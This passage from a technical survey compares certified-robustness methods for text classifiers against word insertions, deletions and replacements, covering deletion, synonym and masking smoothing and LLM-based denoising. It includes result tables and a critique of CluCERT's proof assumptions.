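For IMDB with a minimum deletion rate of 90%, k is 23. A 1,000-word review then has a rate of 97.7%, which raises the highest possible radius against replacements from 6 to 29. The minimum stops short texts from getting rates so low that nothing can be certified.

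The proof is harder because an insertion or deletion now changes the deletion rate as well as the text, so pieces of the common subsequence no longer have the same probabilities in both texts. *AdaptDel* therefore assumes the worst possible base classifier, one that votes for the top class on the pieces that the edit makes less likely. These probabilities depend only on the lengths of the texts and of their common subsequence, so the program can check each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, instead of every altered text.

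A variant called AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. Its base classifier trains before this search, when the final deletion rates aren't known, so it trains on texts with words deleted at random rates between 70% and 99%.

The next table compares both versions with CERT-ED at a fixed 90%. The Yelp task is to predict a review's rating from one to five stars, and the LUN task is to detect unreliable news. The last column is the number of texts within the certified radius of the median test text.

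| Task | Method | Standard accuracy | Mean radius | Texts covered (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | CERT-ED | 58.57% | 0.75 | – |
| Yelp | AdaptDel | 56.98% | 0.99 | – |
| Yelp | AdaptDel+ | 56.22% | 0.77 | – |
| IMDB | CERT-ED | 88.26% | 2.35 | 10^14.5 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel | 87.99% | 2.86 | 10^14.8 |
| IMDB | AdaptDel+ | 88.06% | 2.77 | 10^14.0 |
| SpamAssassin | CERT-ED | 97.81% | 5.03 | 10^38.7 |
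| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel | 97.73% | 6.25 | 10^38.8 |
| SpamAssassin | AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 | 10^72.7 |
| LUN | CERT-ED | 98.20% | 4.94 | 10^37.7 |
| LUN | AdaptDel | 97.88% | 5.65 | 10^38.9 |
| LUN | AdaptDel+ | 95.09% | 10.69 | 10^66.9 |

On Yelp, where the unsmoothed network reached 69.25%, the median review got no certificate at all.

*AdaptDel* reports an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude", which refers to the last column. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ covers about 10^34 times as many texts as CERT-ED, and on LUN about 10^29 times as many. These factors are so large because each additional edit can put any of about 50,000 words in any of a few hundred places, which multiplies the number of texts by several million. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ certifies roughly 11 edits instead of CERT-ED's 6.

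Most of that improvement comes from deleting more words rather than from adapting the rate. With a fixed deletion rate of 95%, CERT-ED covers 10^67.0 texts on SpamAssassin and has a higher standard accuracy than AdaptDel+. AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% covers 10^69.8, less than one edit more. On IMDB at 95%, the adaptive rate does slightly worse than the fixed one by this measure. Medians understate the benefit of adapting the rate, however, because it mainly helps long texts. With a minimum of 90%, plain AdaptDel had a mean radius 14% to 32% larger than CERT-ED's on the four tasks, while its standard accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points.

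Deletion smoothing also resists attacks that make more edits than the certificates cover. On 200 IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack, which replaces important words, lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 94% to 6%, CERT-ED's from 86% to 58%, and AdaptDel's from 86.5% to 57.5%. Against two attacks that can also insert words, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than CERT-ED and AdaptDel.

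### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified text classifiers against the kind of attacker that Jia and colleagues studied, who may replace every word with a synonym from a fixed table. To make each noisy copy of a text, the method replaces every word with a random member of that word's replacement set, which holds up to 100 related words, including the word itself.

If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the copies change only as far as the two replacement sets differ. With 90 of 100 members in common, the swap can affect at most 10% of the votes. For a whole text, the limit is

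largest change in any class's share = 1 − product of the overlaps

where each word's overlap is the smallest fraction that its set shares with the set of any of its synonyms. The program certifies a text if the top class leads the runner-up by more than twice this limit. For example, if ten words have an overlap of 0.99 and the rest have an overlap of 1, the limit is 9.6%, so the lead must exceed about 19 points.

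If every word in an average IMDB review had an overlap of 0.99, an attacker could affect 90% of the votes and no certificate would be possible. SAFER can certify long reviews only because most words have an overlap of exactly 1. These include words without synonyms and words from small synonym groups. All the words in such a group share one replacement set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the copies.

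SAFER trains the base classifier on sentences with the same random replacements. Ye and colleagues write that ordinary training is possible but that this step improves the result. With a convolutional network, SAFER reached 81.16% certified accuracy on IMDB, compared with 79.74% for the interval training of Jia and colleagues on the same synonym sets. The gap was larger on Amazon reviews, where SAFER reached 24.92% and interval training 14.00%. Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the replacement sets. With 20 words per set, certified accuracy on IMDB fell to 65.58% because the sets overlapped too little. With 1,000 words per set, the replacements distorted the reviews so much that standard accuracy fell from 88.09% to 67.54%.

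Certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.35% with BERT as the base classifier, a model for which interval bounds had given no usable certificates. Ye and colleagues trained only BERT's top layer on the altered sentences. Replacing a word with a synonym damages a sentence far less than deleting the word, so a pretrained network may need little adjustment to handle synonym replacements.

### Random masks

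RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces random words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. Two texts that differ in d words give identical copies whenever the masks cover all d places. If ten random words of a 100-word text stay unmasked, the masks cover six given places with probability 0.522, close to the 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for deletion. The radii are therefore similar, but they cover only replacements, because masking preserves word positions. Inserting one word shifts every word after it, so the certificate no longer applies.

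Huang and colleagues used the same training procedure for RanMASK, which masks random words, and CERT-ED, which deletes them, and trained each on texts altered by its own method. On the short articles of AG-News, masking at 90% did better, with 92.43% standard accuracy and a median radius of 4, compared with 91.72% and 3 for deletion. The mask symbols show the text's length and the positions of the surviving words, which probably helps when only four words remain. Deletion did better on longer texts. At 95% on SatNews, a set of satirical and real news articles, it had 92.07% standard accuracy and a median radius of 8, compared with 90.10% and 7 for masking. On IMDB at 95%, accuracy fell to 50% with masking but was 85.58% with deletion. Deletion was also about three times as fast.

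### Language models without retraining

For images, a diffusion model can clean up the noisy copies so that the classifier needs no retraining. Self-denoising, a method by Ji and colleagues, does the same for text with a large language model, which fills in the masked words and then classifies the completed sentence. The model's input contains only the unmasked words, so the two steps together form one base classifier and the proof for masking still applies.

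*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed this procedure to make it faster. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program masks some of these words, fills the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary and from word embeddings, and groups the resulting copies by meaning. It keeps only the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies those copies without any retraining, and a vote over its answers decides the label. Generating and processing 1,000 copies was about 6.8 times as fast as with self-denoising.

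The next table gives the average radii, measured in replaced words, that Wang and colleagues report. All three methods used ChatGPT-3.5 and the same shortening step. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's radii do not certify robustness to arbitrary word replacements. The proof assumes that masking a word removes all information about it, but CluCERT replaces each masked word with one of its synonyms. If an attacker changes "great" to "awful", the copies contain synonyms of "awful" even where the program masked it. A proof for synonyms would have to account for how much the original word's synonyms overlap with those of its replacement, as SAFER's does.

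Discarding copies is also a problem because the proof limits the change in votes over all copies, but CluCERT counts only those in the largest group. If that group contains half the copies, an attacker who affects 10% of all copies may affect 20% of the counted ones. The shortening step weakens the guarantee for all three methods, because the radius applies to the shortened text, and an edit to the original could change which words the language model keeps.

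For tasks such as GSM8K, a certificate for one arbitrary replacement would cover edits that change the correct answer, as changing "five apples" to "six apples" usually does. Positive radii on these tasks are therefore desirable only if the attacker is limited to changes that preserve the meaning.

The RanMASK row is more relevant to whether text models need tailored training, because ChatGPT-3.5 classified the masked texts without fine-tuning on them. Its average radius on AG-News was 2.78, not far below the fine-tuned RoBERTa's median of 4. The comparison is rough, because the shortening step, the masking and the way of averaging may all explain part of the difference. Still, a large language model seems able to handle incomplete text that a smaller classifier must first be trained on.

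Accuracy is a stronger reason to keep the tailored training. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, Vicuna, an open language model with seven billion parameters, classified 82.3% of AG-News articles correctly with RanMASK and 84.3% with CluCERT. The much smaller RoBERTa, fine-tuned on masked articles, reached 92.43%. Some of that gap must come from fine-tuning on the task rather than from the masking. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning one language model on intact articles and another on masked ones, then certifying both on the full text.
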